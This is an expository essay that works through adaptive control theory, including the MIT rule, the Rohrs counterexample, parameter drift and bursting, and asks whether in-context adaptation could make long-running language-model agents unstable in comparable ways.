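# Can in-context adaptation make agent behavior unstable over long interactions?

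## Adaptive controllers and agents that learn from their context

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering concerned with controllers that change their own parameters while they run. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces its beginnings to the autopilots of the 1950s. A high-performance aircraft responds differently to its control surfaces at different speeds and altitudes, so an autopilot with constant settings works well in only a small part of that range. By the early 1980s engineers had proved that a large class of adaptive controllers was stable, but they then learned that the proofs did not hold for real machines.

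Language-model agents also change as they run. An agent is a program in which a language model selects an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result before selecting the next one. Past actions and results accumulate in the text that determines what the agent does next, although nobody designed agents as adaptive controllers. Some agents now work through task after task without a restart. It takes a little control theory to state properly the question of whether this can make an agent unstable in the sense that an autopilot can become unstable.

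### The feedback loop and the loop around it

Cruise control in a car is an ordinary feedback loop. The driver sets a target speed, called the reference. The controller compares the measured speed with the reference, and the difference, called the error, determines how far the throttle opens. Engineers call the controlled system, here the car, the plant. A hill is a disturbance, which is something outside the loop that pushes the speed away from the reference. The controller opposes the error by opening the throttle when the car is too slow and closing it when the car is too fast, which keeps the speed near the reference.

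Feedback can also reinforce a disturbance. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, a click travels around the loop repeatedly. Whether it grows or dies out depends on the loop gain, which is the strength of the returning disturbance after one trip divided by its strength before. At a loop gain of 0.5, the click comes back at half strength, then a quarter, and dies out. At 1.1, it has more than doubled after eight trips. A corrective loop can become reinforcing if its corrections arrive too late, because the error may have changed sign by then.

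The cruise controller has a parameter, the amount of throttle per unit of error, which stays fixed in an ordinary loop. An adaptive controller adds a second loop around the first that uses the error to adjust this parameter. Whitaker and colleagues built an early version in 1958, later known as the MIT rule, which moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that it could become unstable, especially when there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. Engineers then turned to adjustment rules with stability proofs.

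### One adaptive controller in full

Model reference adaptive control is the standard design of this type. The designer writes down a reference model, a small simulated system that behaves as the plant ought to behave, and the error becomes the gap between plant and simulation. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, work with about the smallest useful case. Without the safeguard and the complications that their paper adds, it has a plant with a single state $x$, say an aircraft's roll rate, and a control input $u$:

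$$\dot x = a x + u$$

Here $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$, and $a$ is a constant that the designer does not know. The reference model is $\dot x_m = a_m x_m + r$, where $r$ is the pilot's command and $a_m$ is negative, so that the model settles. The controller applies $u = \theta x + r$ and adjusts only $\theta$. Substituting $u$ into the plant gives $\dot x = (a + \theta)x + r$, which matches the reference model exactly when $\theta$ equals $\theta^* = a_m - a$.

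Safe AI Lab's *Introduction to Adaptive Control* (2020), a set of course slides, uses $a = 1$ and $a_m = -4$ in a slightly larger example. With those values, the plant is unstable without control, the ideal parameter is $-5$, and any $\theta$ above $-1$ leaves the loop unstable.

The adaptation law, the rule that turns error into a change of parameter, is

$$\dot\theta = -\gamma x e, \qquad e = x - x_m,$$

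where the positive number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the parameter reacts. If $x$ is positive and too large, the law lowers $\theta$, which lowers $u$. The proof that this works is short. The error obeys $\dot e = a_m e + (\theta - \theta^*)x$. Take the quantity

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}(\theta - \theta^*)^2,$$

which is large when either the error or the parameter is far from its target. In its rate of change the two terms containing $(\theta - \theta^*)xe$ cancel, and what remains is $\dot V = a_m e^2$, which is never positive. So $V$ cannot grow, the error and the parameter stay bounded, and for any bounded command the error goes to zero. Nothing in the argument puts a ceiling on $\gamma$. *On Adaptive Control with Closed-loop Reference Models* (2013), which proves the same for a close variant, treats it as a free design parameter.

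This guarantee covers the error but not the parameter $\theta$. If the command is zero, $x$ dies away, the product $xe$ vanishes, and $\theta$ stops changing, whether or not it has reached its correct value. For $\theta$ to reach that value, the input has to vary enough for long enough, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. The proof also assumes that the plant equation is correct, but real aircraft bend and vibrate, and their actuators lag. Behavior that the designer's model leaves out is called unmodeled dynamics, and Rohrs and colleagues showed in 1982 that it could destabilize adaptive controllers that had been proved stable.

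### Three time scales

Changes in the loop happen at three speeds. With $a_m = -4$, the closed loop settles with a time constant of a quarter of a second. Adaptation is slower. When $x$ is roughly steady and $\gamma x^2$ is small, the parameter approaches its target with a time constant of about $|a_m|/(\gamma x^2)$, which is ten seconds for $\gamma = 0.4$ and $x$ near 1. The plant changes most slowly. An aircraft, for example, grows lighter over hours as it burns fuel.

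The design works well when these speeds are far apart. The loop then settles before the parameter has moved much, so the error carries usable information about the current parameter, and the parameter settles before the plant has changed much. Because the formula contains $x^2$, doubling the size of the signal cuts the adaptation time to roughly a quarter. The speed of adaptation therefore depends on the signal in the loop as well as on the designer's choice of $\gamma$. Once $\gamma x^2$ exceeds 4 in this example, the error and the parameter start to oscillate as they approach their targets.

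### What an agent does at each step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the request. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and submits the whole text again. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user. If the user replies that the diagram lacks something, the harness appends the reply too and the cycle resumes, so each prompt is an exact prefix of the next.

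This accumulated text is the context. Writing $c_t$ for the context at step $t$, $u_t$ for the action and $o_t$ for the tool result, the agent is

$$u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, u_t, o_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the model, which gives a probability to each possible action. Its weights, the numbers that training has set, stay fixed for the whole run. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out, the model retains nothing from one step to the next beyond what the harness puts into its context. Yet the same request can lead to different actions at step 5 and at step 500, because $c_t$ is different. A user who mentions early on that the project uses a certain testing library will tend to get tests written for that library from then on. Change of this sort, with the weights fixed, is in-context adaptation.

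Contexts grow quickly and unevenly. *Context engineering*, a guide from Anthropic (He, 2026), describes a research agent that compares eight long review documents. Its first call to the model contains 1,058 tokens, the word fragments that models process. After one round of reading, which covers four documents, the context contains 166,043 tokens, and by the fifth and last call it contains 335,279. File contents make up about 96% of that total, and the user's assignment about 0.1%. These shares don't measure influence, since a short instruction can govern everything after it, but the assignment stays the same length while the rest of the context grows.

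A model's context window limits how many tokens a single call can hold, so a long run needs a way to shorten its history. Compaction replaces the history with a summary, and Bolin explains that Codex now does this automatically past a set threshold. The method is lossy by design, in He's words. The summary should keep goals, decisions and main findings, but it loses exact wording and the order of events, and a later compaction summarizes the earlier summary along with the rest. A lighter method clears old tool results but keeps the record of each call, on the assumption that the agent can repeat the call if it needs the data. The agent can also write notes to memory files outside the context and read them back later, so a note can remain available after a compaction and after the conversation in which the agent wrote it.

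A long-horizon task ends when its one objective is resolved, however many steps that takes, whereas a long-lived setting, as *Agents in the Large* (2026) defines it, spans many tasks whose effects outlast them. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tests this difference by running the same tasks both with a fresh session for each and in a persistent session, where conversation, files and, in some settings, a separate memory carry over through as many as 40 tasks. In the scalar example, a persistent session corresponds to giving the controller a new command with every task while keeping the value of $\theta$ from the end of the previous one.

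An agent has its own three time scales: the single step, the build-up of context, and changes in the task or in the files and people it deals with. No designer has set them far apart. In He's run, a single step increased the context more than 150-fold, which would be a very abrupt change for an adapting parameter. An agent can also meet a new task, a new repository or a compaction at any point, even before its behavior has settled after the last one.

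### Offset, drift, burst and divergence

When people say an agent "drifts", they may mean any of four things, which control engineers distinguish because they require different fixes.

A bounded offset is an error that settles at a nonzero value. In the scalar example, with $\theta$ frozen at its ideal $-5$, a constant push of 0.4 on the plant holds the state 0.1 away from the reference model for as long as the push lasts. An agent with a bounded offset might check its work less after a dozen tasks than it would with a fresh context, but just as much after two hundred tasks as after a dozen.

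In slow drift, the adapted quantity keeps moving. If $\theta$ is unfrozen in the same example and the command is set to zero, the push holds $x$ and $e$ on the same side of zero. Their product stays positive, so the law lowers $\theta$ without end, even though the error looks small throughout. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described this slow instability as a phenomenon new to adaptive systems, one that engineers had not seen in feedback loops with fixed parameters. In an agent, it would look like a habit that shifts a little further with every task while the finished work still passes its tests. Comparing the agent's choices with those of a fresh copy on the same task might reveal the shift, which a score for finished work would miss.

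Temporary instability is a period of large errors that ends by itself. Engineers call it bursting when it follows a long period of small errors. For example, a coding agent might work smoothly for hours, spend forty steps making and reverting the same edit, and then resume normal work. This would barely change its average performance over the whole run.

Divergence is growth that continues until an actuator reaches its stop or something breaks. It is the hardest of the four to apply to agents, because nearly all measurements of agents have a maximum, such as 100% for a failure rate or the window size for context length. The closest equivalent is a run in which each error makes further errors more likely, with a loop gain of 1 or more, until the agent fails at almost every step and does not recover unless someone intervenes. On a graph, the failure rate would level off near 100% and could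 be mistaken for a bounded offset, which has a quite different cause.

Short runs also cannot distinguish an offset from drift, because a quantity that will settle after 200 tasks rises in a nearly straight line over the first 20, as a drifting one does.

Zhang and colleagues propose a single definition of stability for agent runs. Let $V(s_t)$ be the distance between the agent's state and the set of states consistent with its goal. The run is stable if this distance never increases in expectation from one step to the next. The definition is borrowed directly from proofs like the one above, but it classifies some runs oddly. An agent that makes no progress counts as stable, and one that takes working code apart to rebuild it, as programmers ordinarily do, may count as unstable. That depends on the distance measure, which the definition leaves to each task. The four outcomes are less elegant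 than this definition but easier to observe.

### Shared mechanism or resemblance

Control engineers and AI researchers disagree about which part of an agent corresponds to which part of a control loop. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats the context as the system's state, the model as the regulator and tool results as the feedback signal. Zhang and colleagues treat the harness as the controller and the model as a policy that the harness governs. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, use separate variables for memory and adapted parameters. In their framework, an agent with fixed weights and a growing context has a changing memory but may have no changing parameters.

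The boundary between state and parameter is largely a convention, so this does not settle the matter. In the scalar example, $\theta$ is also a state of the combined system, with its own differential equation. We call it a parameter because it determines how the controller responds to $x$. The earlier part of a context may likewise determine how an agent responds to the newest tool result. Whether it does so in any regular way is a question for the theory of in-context learning.

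Eslami and Yu remark that unbounded accumulated context may cause drift. They offer this as an engineering caution and do not test it on language-model agents. In the linear case of their equations, they assume a memory in which old content fades by itself. Old content in an append-only transcript does not fade unless the model in practice gives it less and less weight.

Agents inherently share some of the features that made adaptive loops fail. The history accumulates, and much of it is the agent's own output or the result of its actions, so the agent adapts to data that it helped to produce. Other features are missing or unknown. An agent has no explicit adaptation law and often no measured error, and unlike $\theta$, it starts with a great deal of trained skill at noticing and correcting mistakes. How well the comparison holds depends on whether a mistake in the context, without outside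 intervention, makes the next mistake more or less likely, and by how much.

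## How a small persistent error can drive an adaptive controller unstable

The result that undermined confidence in the stability proofs first appeared in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, 1982). Rohrs examined four continuous-time and three discrete-time adaptive algorithms, all of which had stability proofs. He concluded that all of them could become unstable on a real plant, because real plants have unmodeled dynamics and disturbances that can't be measured. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) developed the argument more fully in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, and control engineers still call the plant they simulated the Rohrs counterexample.

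The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists similar failures that other researchers had found, including examples by Egardt from 1979 and by Ioannou and Kokotovic from 1983. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* reports that instability in an adaptive controller had also contributed to the crash of an X-15 research aircraft. Rohrs added an explanation that covered nearly every algorithm then in use.

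### What the proofs assumed

The proof for the scalar example works because two terms containing $(\theta-\theta^*)xe$ cancel. They cancel only if a wrong parameter acts on the error through a single first-order lag, as it does when the plant equation is exact. For larger plants, the proofs of the late 1970s obtained a similar property by assuming the designer knew the plant's relative degree. The relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros, or roughly the number of lags in series between the control input and the output.

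Knowing the relative degree let the designer make the path from parameter error to output error positive real, which limits its phase shift. When a sine wave enters a linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency but with a different size and a delay. Engineers express this delay as an angle, called the phase shift. A quarter of a cycle is 90°, and half a cycle is 180°, which inverts the wave. In a positive real system, the phase shift is at most 90° at every frequency.

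This limit matters because an adaptation law multiplies two signals. Averaged over a cycle, the product of a sine wave and a copy shifted by $\varphi$ is proportional to $\cos\varphi$, which is positive below 90° and negative just above it. If the shift exceeds 90°, the law moves the parameter the wrong way on average.

Real plants exceed the 90° limit. A single first-order lag already approaches 90° at high frequencies, and every actuator, sensor or bending mode that the model omits adds more phase shift. Even if the omitted part is very fast, the shift still passes 90°, only at a higher frequency. Kokotovic and colleagues therefore describe positive realness as not robust, because small "parasitic" time constants can destroy it.

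Fixed controllers have to work on the same imperfect plants. Their designers keep the gain low at frequencies where the model is unreliable and leave a safety margin. In a linear loop with fixed settings, a disturbance can make the output worse but doesn't affect the loop's stability. An adaptive loop has neither protection because its gain depends on the signals passing through it, so a disturbance can move the gain past the margin.

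### Why the parameter keeps moving

Let $w$ be the signal that an adapted parameter multiplies, which is $x$ in the scalar example. Suppose that $w$ and the error both contain a sine wave of the same frequency:

$$w = b + c\sin\omega t, \qquad e = a\sin(\omega t+\varphi).$$

The adaptation law integrates their product, which is

$$we = ab\sin(\omega t+\varphi) + \frac{ac}{2}\cos\varphi - \frac{ac}{2}\cos(2\omega t+\varphi).$$

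The first and last terms oscillate, and their integrals stay bounded. The middle term is a constant, so its integral is a ramp:

$$\int_0^t we\,d\tau = \frac{ac}{2}\cos(\varphi)\,t + \text{bounded terms}.$$

The parameter drifts steadily for as long as both waves last, unless they are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. With $\omega = 8$, $a = c = 0.1$, $b = 0$, $\varphi = 0$ and an adaptation gain of 1, the parameter wobbles by about 0.0003 and drifts by 0.005 per second, which adds up to 18 in an hour.

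Rohrs and colleagues describe this as infinite gain in the adaptation mechanism. They measure the size of a signal by the square root of the integral of its square up to time $T$. By that measure, a steady sine wave at the input grows as $T^{1/2}$ and a ramp at the output grows as $T^{3/2}$, so the ratio of output to input grows in proportion to $T$, without bound. Every algorithm in the thesis contains some version of the same chain, in which the controller multiplies two signals, integrates the product and multiplies again.

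A disturbance can supply the two matching waves. If a plant's measured output contains mains hum, so does $w$. The error $e$ is the measured output minus the output of the reference model, a simulation with no hum, so $e$ contains the same hum with the same size and phase. In the first-order case, this gives $a = c$ and $\varphi = 0$, and the drift rate is $c^2/2$ times the adaptation gain. The drift is therefore always toward stronger feedback. Because its rate is proportional to $c^2$, the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, as Rohrs and colleagues state.

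If the plant and the reference model respond differently to a command, the command can also put matching waves into both signals. The drift may then stop by itself, because changing the parameters changes the mismatch, and the average of $we$ can reach zero.

### Instability by phase and instability by drift

In the simulations the plant was

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229},$$

where $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. The designer's model contained only the first factor, a lag of one second. The second factor amounts to two further lags of about a fifteenth of a second each. They are heavily damped, and a sensible designer might well leave them out. The reference model was $3/(s+3)$. The controller applied $u = k_y y + k_r r$, where $y$ is the output, and adapted both the feedback gain $k_y$ and the command gain $k_r$. They started at $-0.65$ and $1.14$, values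 at which the loop is stable if nothing adapts. The last run in the table used a different fast part, $100/(s^2+8s+100)$, which is slower and less damped.

| Command $r$ | Disturbance at the output | Plotted run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | 20 s | unstable |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | 20 s | settles |
| $2$ | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | 72 s | unstable |
| $2$ | $0.5\sin 8t$ | 560 s | unstable after drift |
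| $0$ | $3$, constant | 1,120 s | unstable after drift |
| $2$ (other fast part) | $0.1\sin 8t$ | 560 s | unstable after drift |

The runs at 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles per second, failed because of the phase shift in the feedback loop. The controller multiplies the ramping parameter by $w$ and feeds the result back into the plant, so at the frequency $\omega$ the adaptation mechanism acts as an amplifier whose gain rises steadily. This is harmless if the rest of the loop shifts the wave by much less than 180°. At 16.1 radians per second the shift is 180°, which cancels the minus sign in the feedback, so each returning wave reinforces the one before. Once the loop gain at that frequency passes 1, everything in the loop grows quickly.

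A rough calculation gives the right timing for the first run. The command gain multiplies a wave of amplitude 1.85, so the adaptation amplifies an error at that frequency by about $1.85^2/2 \cdot t$, or $1.7t$. The rest of the loop passes on about 6% of it, so the product reaches 1 after roughly ten seconds. At that point, both gains were still well inside the range where the loop would have been stable with adaptation switched off, so checking their values would have given no warning.

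How fast this happens depends heavily on which parameters adapt. Hussain and colleagues simulated the same plant and command but fixed the command gain at 1.5, so only the feedback gain adapted. That gain multiplies only the plant's output, and less than a tenth of the 16.1 rad/s wave reaches the output. The feedback gain took 1,377 seconds to reach the limit they set for it.

The original controller settled when the command's frequency was 8 radians per second. An MIT report by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), which has the same title as the journal article, gives the phase shift at that frequency as 133°, too little for the returning wave to reinforce itself.

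A disturbance of the same frequency had a different effect. With a constant command and $0.5\sin 8t$ added to the output, the output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, as one would expect from a working controller with a noisy sensor. But the feedback gain kept drifting, and once it had drifted too far, the loop went unstable. Hussain and colleagues derive a stability condition that puts the limit for this plant at about $-17$. Rohrs and colleagues also tried other frequencies, and with a constant command, none of their systems could counter the drift at any frequency tried.

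A constant disturbance had the same effect, but it had to be larger to act in a comparable time because feedback suppresses constant disturbances better than fast ones. In the last run, the disturbance was only 0.1 and the gain drifted more slowly. But with the slower, less damped part in the plant, the loop fails at a feedback gain of roughly $-4.4$, so the gain had less far to drift and the loop failed after about as long as before.

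### A worked example

The following example is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. It is the scalar plant from earlier with $a = 1$, a command of zero and a constant disturbance $d$. The state is then also the error. Writing $k$ for $-\theta$, so that $k$ is the strength of the feedback, the system is

$$\dot x = x + z + d, \qquad \dot k = x^2,$$

where the designer believes that $z$ is simply the control input $u = -kx$. In reality $u$ passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds before it reaches the plant. Let $d = 1$ and $k(0) = 2$.

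Start by holding $k$ fixed. The behavior of the loop then depends on the roots of

$$0.01s^3 + 0.19s^2 + 0.8s + (k-1) = 0.$$

By the standard stability test for a cubic, the loop is stable if $k-1$ lies between 0 and $0.19 \times 0.8/0.01 = 15.2$, so the feedback strength $k$ must be between 1 and 16.2. Weaker feedback can't stop the plant from diverging on its own, and with stronger feedback the delayed corrections start to reinforce the error.

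Now let $k$ adapt. It moves slowly compared with the loop, so at any moment $x$ is close to its resting value for the current gain, $d/(k-1)$. Putting this into the adaptation law gives

$$\dot k = \frac{d^2}{(k-1)^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (k-1)^3 \approx 1 + 3d^2t.$$

After one minute, $k$ is about 6.7 and the error has fallen from 1 to 0.18. After ten minutes, $k$ is 13.2 and the error is 0.08. An operator watching the error would see the controller improving, but more and more slowly. At about 19.5 minutes, $k$ reaches 16.2 and the error is 0.066, its lowest value so far.

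Any small oscillation at around 9 radians per second now grows instead of dying out. It grows slowly at first, so it may go unnoticed for some more minutes. But the oscillation adds to $x^2$, so $k$ rises faster, and this makes the oscillation grow faster too. The gain $k$ cannot come back down, because $x^2$ is never negative. In some other adaptive loops, a large oscillation pushes the parameter back, causing a burst instead of a divergence.

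Halving the disturbance changes only the factor $d^2$, so failure takes four times as long, about 4,680 seconds. Making the lags ten times shorter delays failure much more. It raises the limit on $k$ to about 196, and because the time grows as the cube of the distance $k$ must drift, reaching the limit takes about four weeks, so the failure would not show up in a one-day test.

The failure requires both the disturbance and the lags. Without the disturbance, $x$ dies away and $k$ stops at a safe value if the starting error is moderate, with or without the lags. If only the lags are removed, $k$ still rises forever, but the loop is stable for every $k$ above 1 and the error keeps shrinking.

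Nguyen works through an example similar to the case without lags. The plant is first-order, the adaptive law is again driven by $x^2$, and he chooses the disturbance so that the exact solution is known. With his numbers, the gain passes $-180$ within 5,000 seconds while the state falls to about 0.03. The disturbance decays to zero, but so slowly that the gain still grows without bound.

An agent could fail in this way only if an error that adaptation cannot remove made a tendency in one direction build up in its context, and if its finished work didn't show how close it was to a limit. An agent that drops old content or can correct the underlying error is closer to the harmless versions of the example.

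### What the counterexample proved

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues softened their claims between 1982 and 1985. In their 1982 conference paper, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, they concluded that any practical design would, with high probability, become unstable. Their simulations went unstable under disturbances of a few millionths. In the 1983 report, they used disturbances of 0.5 and 3.0 and thanked Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic for finding errors in the earlier simulations. They still denied that the algorithms were serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 they accepted the algorithms for situations where a stable backup controller or some other "safety net" could take over. They had also dropped an earlier claim that a command at any frequency would cause instability if it left a steady error.

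The correction is important, even though it appears in an acknowledgement. According to the journal article, drift leads to instability however small the disturbance. This is mathematically true, but with a small disturbance it can take a very long time. For the run with a constant disturbance of 3.0, the method of the worked example predicts that the gain reaches its limit after about 800 seconds, which is consistent with the plotted run of 1,120 seconds that ends in instability. Under the inverse-square rule, a disturbance of three millionths would need about 25 million years. Whether drift threatens a real machine depends on the size of the disturbance, the distance to the limit and how long the machine runs between resets.

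In a commentary printed directly after the article by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, accepted the simulations but attributed the instability to poor excitation. A constant command contains enough information to determine one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. With this plant, a constant command produces zero steady error whenever $k_r = 0.5 - k_y$. The ideal setting, $k_y = -1$ and $k_r = 1.5$, satisfies that equation, but so do $-10$ with $10.5$ and $-20$ with $20.5$, and the loop is unstable at the last of these. Because a constant command doesn't distinguish these settings, a disturbance can move the gains along the line until they are large enough to make the loop unstable.

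A sinusoidal command, by contrast, can determine two parameters, and Åström's analysis showed that the line of possible resting places then shrinks to a point. He argued that unmodeled dynamics would cause no difficulty if the command's frequency was low enough for the model to be accurate and its amplitude was large enough to outweigh noise. If the command could not meet these conditions, the engineer could add test signals or switch adaptation off. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data" and noted that several practical adaptive systems already used variations of these schemes.

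A loop can be stable even if it violates the assumptions of the proofs, because those assumptions are sufficient for stability but not necessary. In the simulations, the plant violates positive realness in every run, with a phase shift of 133° at 8 radians per second, but the loop with a command at that frequency still settled.

Rohrs and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument about excitation. The wave at 16.1 radians per second destabilizes the loop even though it counts as sufficiently exciting by the usual measure. They replied that the controller needs enough excitation at low frequencies to outweigh the destabilizing signals. Even then, it may tolerate only extremely small modeling errors and disturbances. Åström conceded that an engineer often cannot assume anything about the command. A controller that holds a temperature or pressure has a constant command by design, and its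 users would not welcome test signals.

The two explanations of drift are compatible. The adaptation law multiplies two signals that both contain the disturbance, and Rohrs identified the resulting correlation as what moves the parameter. Åström explained why nothing holds the parameter in place. They disagreed about how often both conditions occur in practice, which neither the theorem nor the simulations could settle.

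The phase instability is the weaker of the two findings because it needs a substantial signal near one critical frequency, and engineers can keep commands away from that frequency, as Rohrs and colleagues acknowledged. Nguyen observes that a different starting gain or command frequency can be enough to stabilize the loop. Drift is harder to avoid because engineers don't choose the disturbances. Low-pass filters did not solve the problem. Rohrs's thesis showed that filtering the plant's output leaves the basic mechanism intact, and that filtering the error only moves the destabilizing input to a lower frequency.

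Later work found that this lesson applies only to adaptation laws that integrate without any safeguard. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (Ioannou and Kokotovic, 1984) distinguished five types of instability, including drift, and gave conditions under which a modified law avoids all five from a large set of starting points. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* stabilizes the original plant with a different adaptive method. Hussain and colleagues stabilize it by capping the parameter, and the loop goes unstable again when they remove the cap. According to Nguyen, common repairs such as dead zones, leakage and projection keep the error bounded, but it no longer goes to zero.

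Stability proofs now cover much broader classes of plant with unmodeled dynamics. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for nonlinear plants with random noise, even if the model omits a term that grows in proportion to the plant's inputs and outputs. The constant of proportionality must stay below a fixed threshold, which depends on the model and on bounds for the noise. An engineer therefore still needs an upper limit on how much the model leaves out to rely on the theorem.

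## Temporary instability, fast adaptation and changes of controller

Rohrs's drift needs a disturbance to move the parameter and unmodeled dynamics to turn the movement into instability. Other adaptive loops fail without a disturbance, and some fail even when the designer's model is exact. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) reviews several such cases and concludes that practitioners who distrust adaptive control have good reason to. His examples fail because adaptation is too fast for the plant, the data vary too little to determine the parameters, or the old model doesn't suit a new controller.

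### The MIT rule and the size of the command

The MIT rule can fail even when the designer knows everything about the plant except one number. Let the plant be $k_pZ_p(s)$, where $Z_p(s)$ is known and stable and the gain $k_p$ is positive but unknown. The reference model is $k_mZ_p(s)$. The controller multiplies the command $r$ by an adjustable gain $\theta$, so plant and model agree when $\theta = k_m/k_p$. Since a change in $\theta$ alters the error $e = y - y_m$ in proportion to the model's output $y_m$, the steepest way to reduce the squared error is

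$$\dot\theta = -g\,e\,y_m,$$

where $g$ sets the speed of adaptation.

Now hold the command at a constant value $R$. The model's output settles at a constant proportional to $k_mR$, and the constant of proportionality can go into $g$, so the law becomes $\dot\theta = -g k_m R\,e$. The plant receives $\theta R$ as its input, so its output is $k_pZ_p(s)$ acting on $\theta R$. Putting this into the law, with $s$ again standing for differentiation, gives the equation that decides stability:

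$$s + g\,k_m k_p R^2 Z_p(s) = 0.$$

The loop is stable if every solution has a negative real part. For $Z_p = 1/(s^2+as+b)$ the equation is a cubic, $s^3 + as^2 + bs + g k_m k_p R^2 = 0$, and the loop becomes unstable once $g k_m k_p R^2$ exceeds $ab$.

With $a = b = 1$ and $g k_m k_p = 1$, the limit is $R = 1$. At a command of 0.8, the left-hand quantity is 0.64, and any oscillation in the loop halves about every six seconds. At a command of 1.6, it is 2.56, and the oscillation doubles about every three seconds. Both cases have the same controller and plant and no disturbance, and they differ only in the size of the requested output.

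The command is squared because a larger command makes the error larger for a given mistake in $\theta$, and the rule then multiplies that error by a larger $y_m$. If the plant responded instantly, $\theta$ would approach its target with a time constant of $1/(g k_m k_p R^2)$, which is 1.6 seconds at the smaller command and 0.4 seconds at the larger. But the plant's oscillations take about two seconds to die down by a factor of $e$, so at the larger command the rule keeps changing $\theta$ before the output reflects the earlier changes. By the time the output catches up, $\theta$ has gone too far, the error changes sign, and the rule overshoots in the other direction.

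The scalar example at the start was stable at any speed of adaptation because its law keeps $V$ from growing, and $V$ includes the parameter error. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that the MIT rule accounts only for the output error.

A smaller $g$ raises the limit on $R$ but doesn't remove it, and the designer of an autopilot has little control over the size of the pilot's commands. This is why Anderson calls the failure of the MIT rule unpredictable.

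An agent could overreact in a similar way if its corrections take effect slowly. Suppose a coding agent changes a configuration file, and the tests that would show the effect take an hour. If short, routine log messages arrive in the meantime, the agent may wait. But a long, alarming error log may prompt it to change the file repeatedly before it sees the result of the first change. The model and harness would be the same in both runs, so a test with mild inputs would not reveal the problem.

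### Bursting

Adaptation can also fail because too little happens in the loop. Consider a plant $\dot y = -cy + bu$ with both $b$ and $c$ unknown. The designer wants deviations from the command to die away as $e^{-dt}$, which means placing the closed loop's pole at $-d$. The controller keeps running estimates $\hat b$ and $\hat c$ and uses them as if they were correct:

$$u = -ky + \frac{d}{\hat b}\,r, \qquad k = \frac{d-\hat c}{\hat b}.$$

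Under a constant command, $y$ and $u$ settle, and the plant equation reduces to $cy = bu$, which determines only the ratio $b/c$. A little noise can then move the estimates of $b$ and $c$ together along a line, as with the two gains in the Rohrs counterexample.

The true pole of the loop is $-(c+bk)$. If the estimates have the right ratio, then $b\hat c/\hat b = c$, and

$$-(c+bk) = -\left(c + \frac{bd}{\hat b} - \frac{b\hat c}{\hat b}\right) = -\frac{bd}{\hat b}.$$

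Take $b = c = 1$ and $d = 5$. When both estimates equal 1, the pole is at $-5$, as the designer intended. When both have drifted to 0.1, the pole is at $-50$. The output still matches the command exactly and deviations die away ten times faster than intended, so an operator would see no problem. When both are $-0.1$, the pole is at $+50$, and a deviation of one millionth grows to 1 in less than 0.3 seconds. As the estimates move from 0.1 to $-0.1$, $\hat b$ passes through zero and $k$ becomes infinite, although a digital estimator can step across zero from one sample to the next. A real plant with extra lags would go unstable even earlier, since $k$ is already 49 when the estimates are 0.1.

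The burst supplies the missing information. With both estimates at $-0.1$, $k$ is $-51$, so the controller responds to a deviation in $y$ with a deviation 51 times as large in $u$. According to the estimated model, $y$ should then shrink at a rate of 5, but it grows at a rate of 50. The estimator now has a very large error, after a long period with almost none. The growth also provides a second equation, $51b - c = 50$, which together with $b = c$ from the quiet period has only one solution, $b = c = 1$. The estimates move back toward the true values, the loop settles, the signals go flat, and the estimates can drift again.

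Bursting can occur with a single parameter too, if the model is wrong. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, uses a process that moves in steps,

$$y(t+1) = \theta_0 y(t) + a + u(t),$$

with a controller $u = -\hat\theta y + y_0$ whose designer has left out the constant $a$. The estimate comes to rest only at $\hat\theta = \theta_0 + a/y_0$. There the output is exactly $y_0$, as it should be, although the parameter is wrong. With $\theta_0 = 1.5$, $y_0 = 1$ and $a = 0.9$, the resting value is 2.4, and the loop settles. But for a fixed $\hat\theta$ the loop is stable only up to 2.5. If $a$ is 1.1 instead, the estimator steers toward 2.6, and the output begins to swing from step to step with growing amplitude. Once the swings are large, the neglected constant hardly matters by comparison, the estimate falls back toward 1.5, and the swings stop. Then the slow climb resumes.

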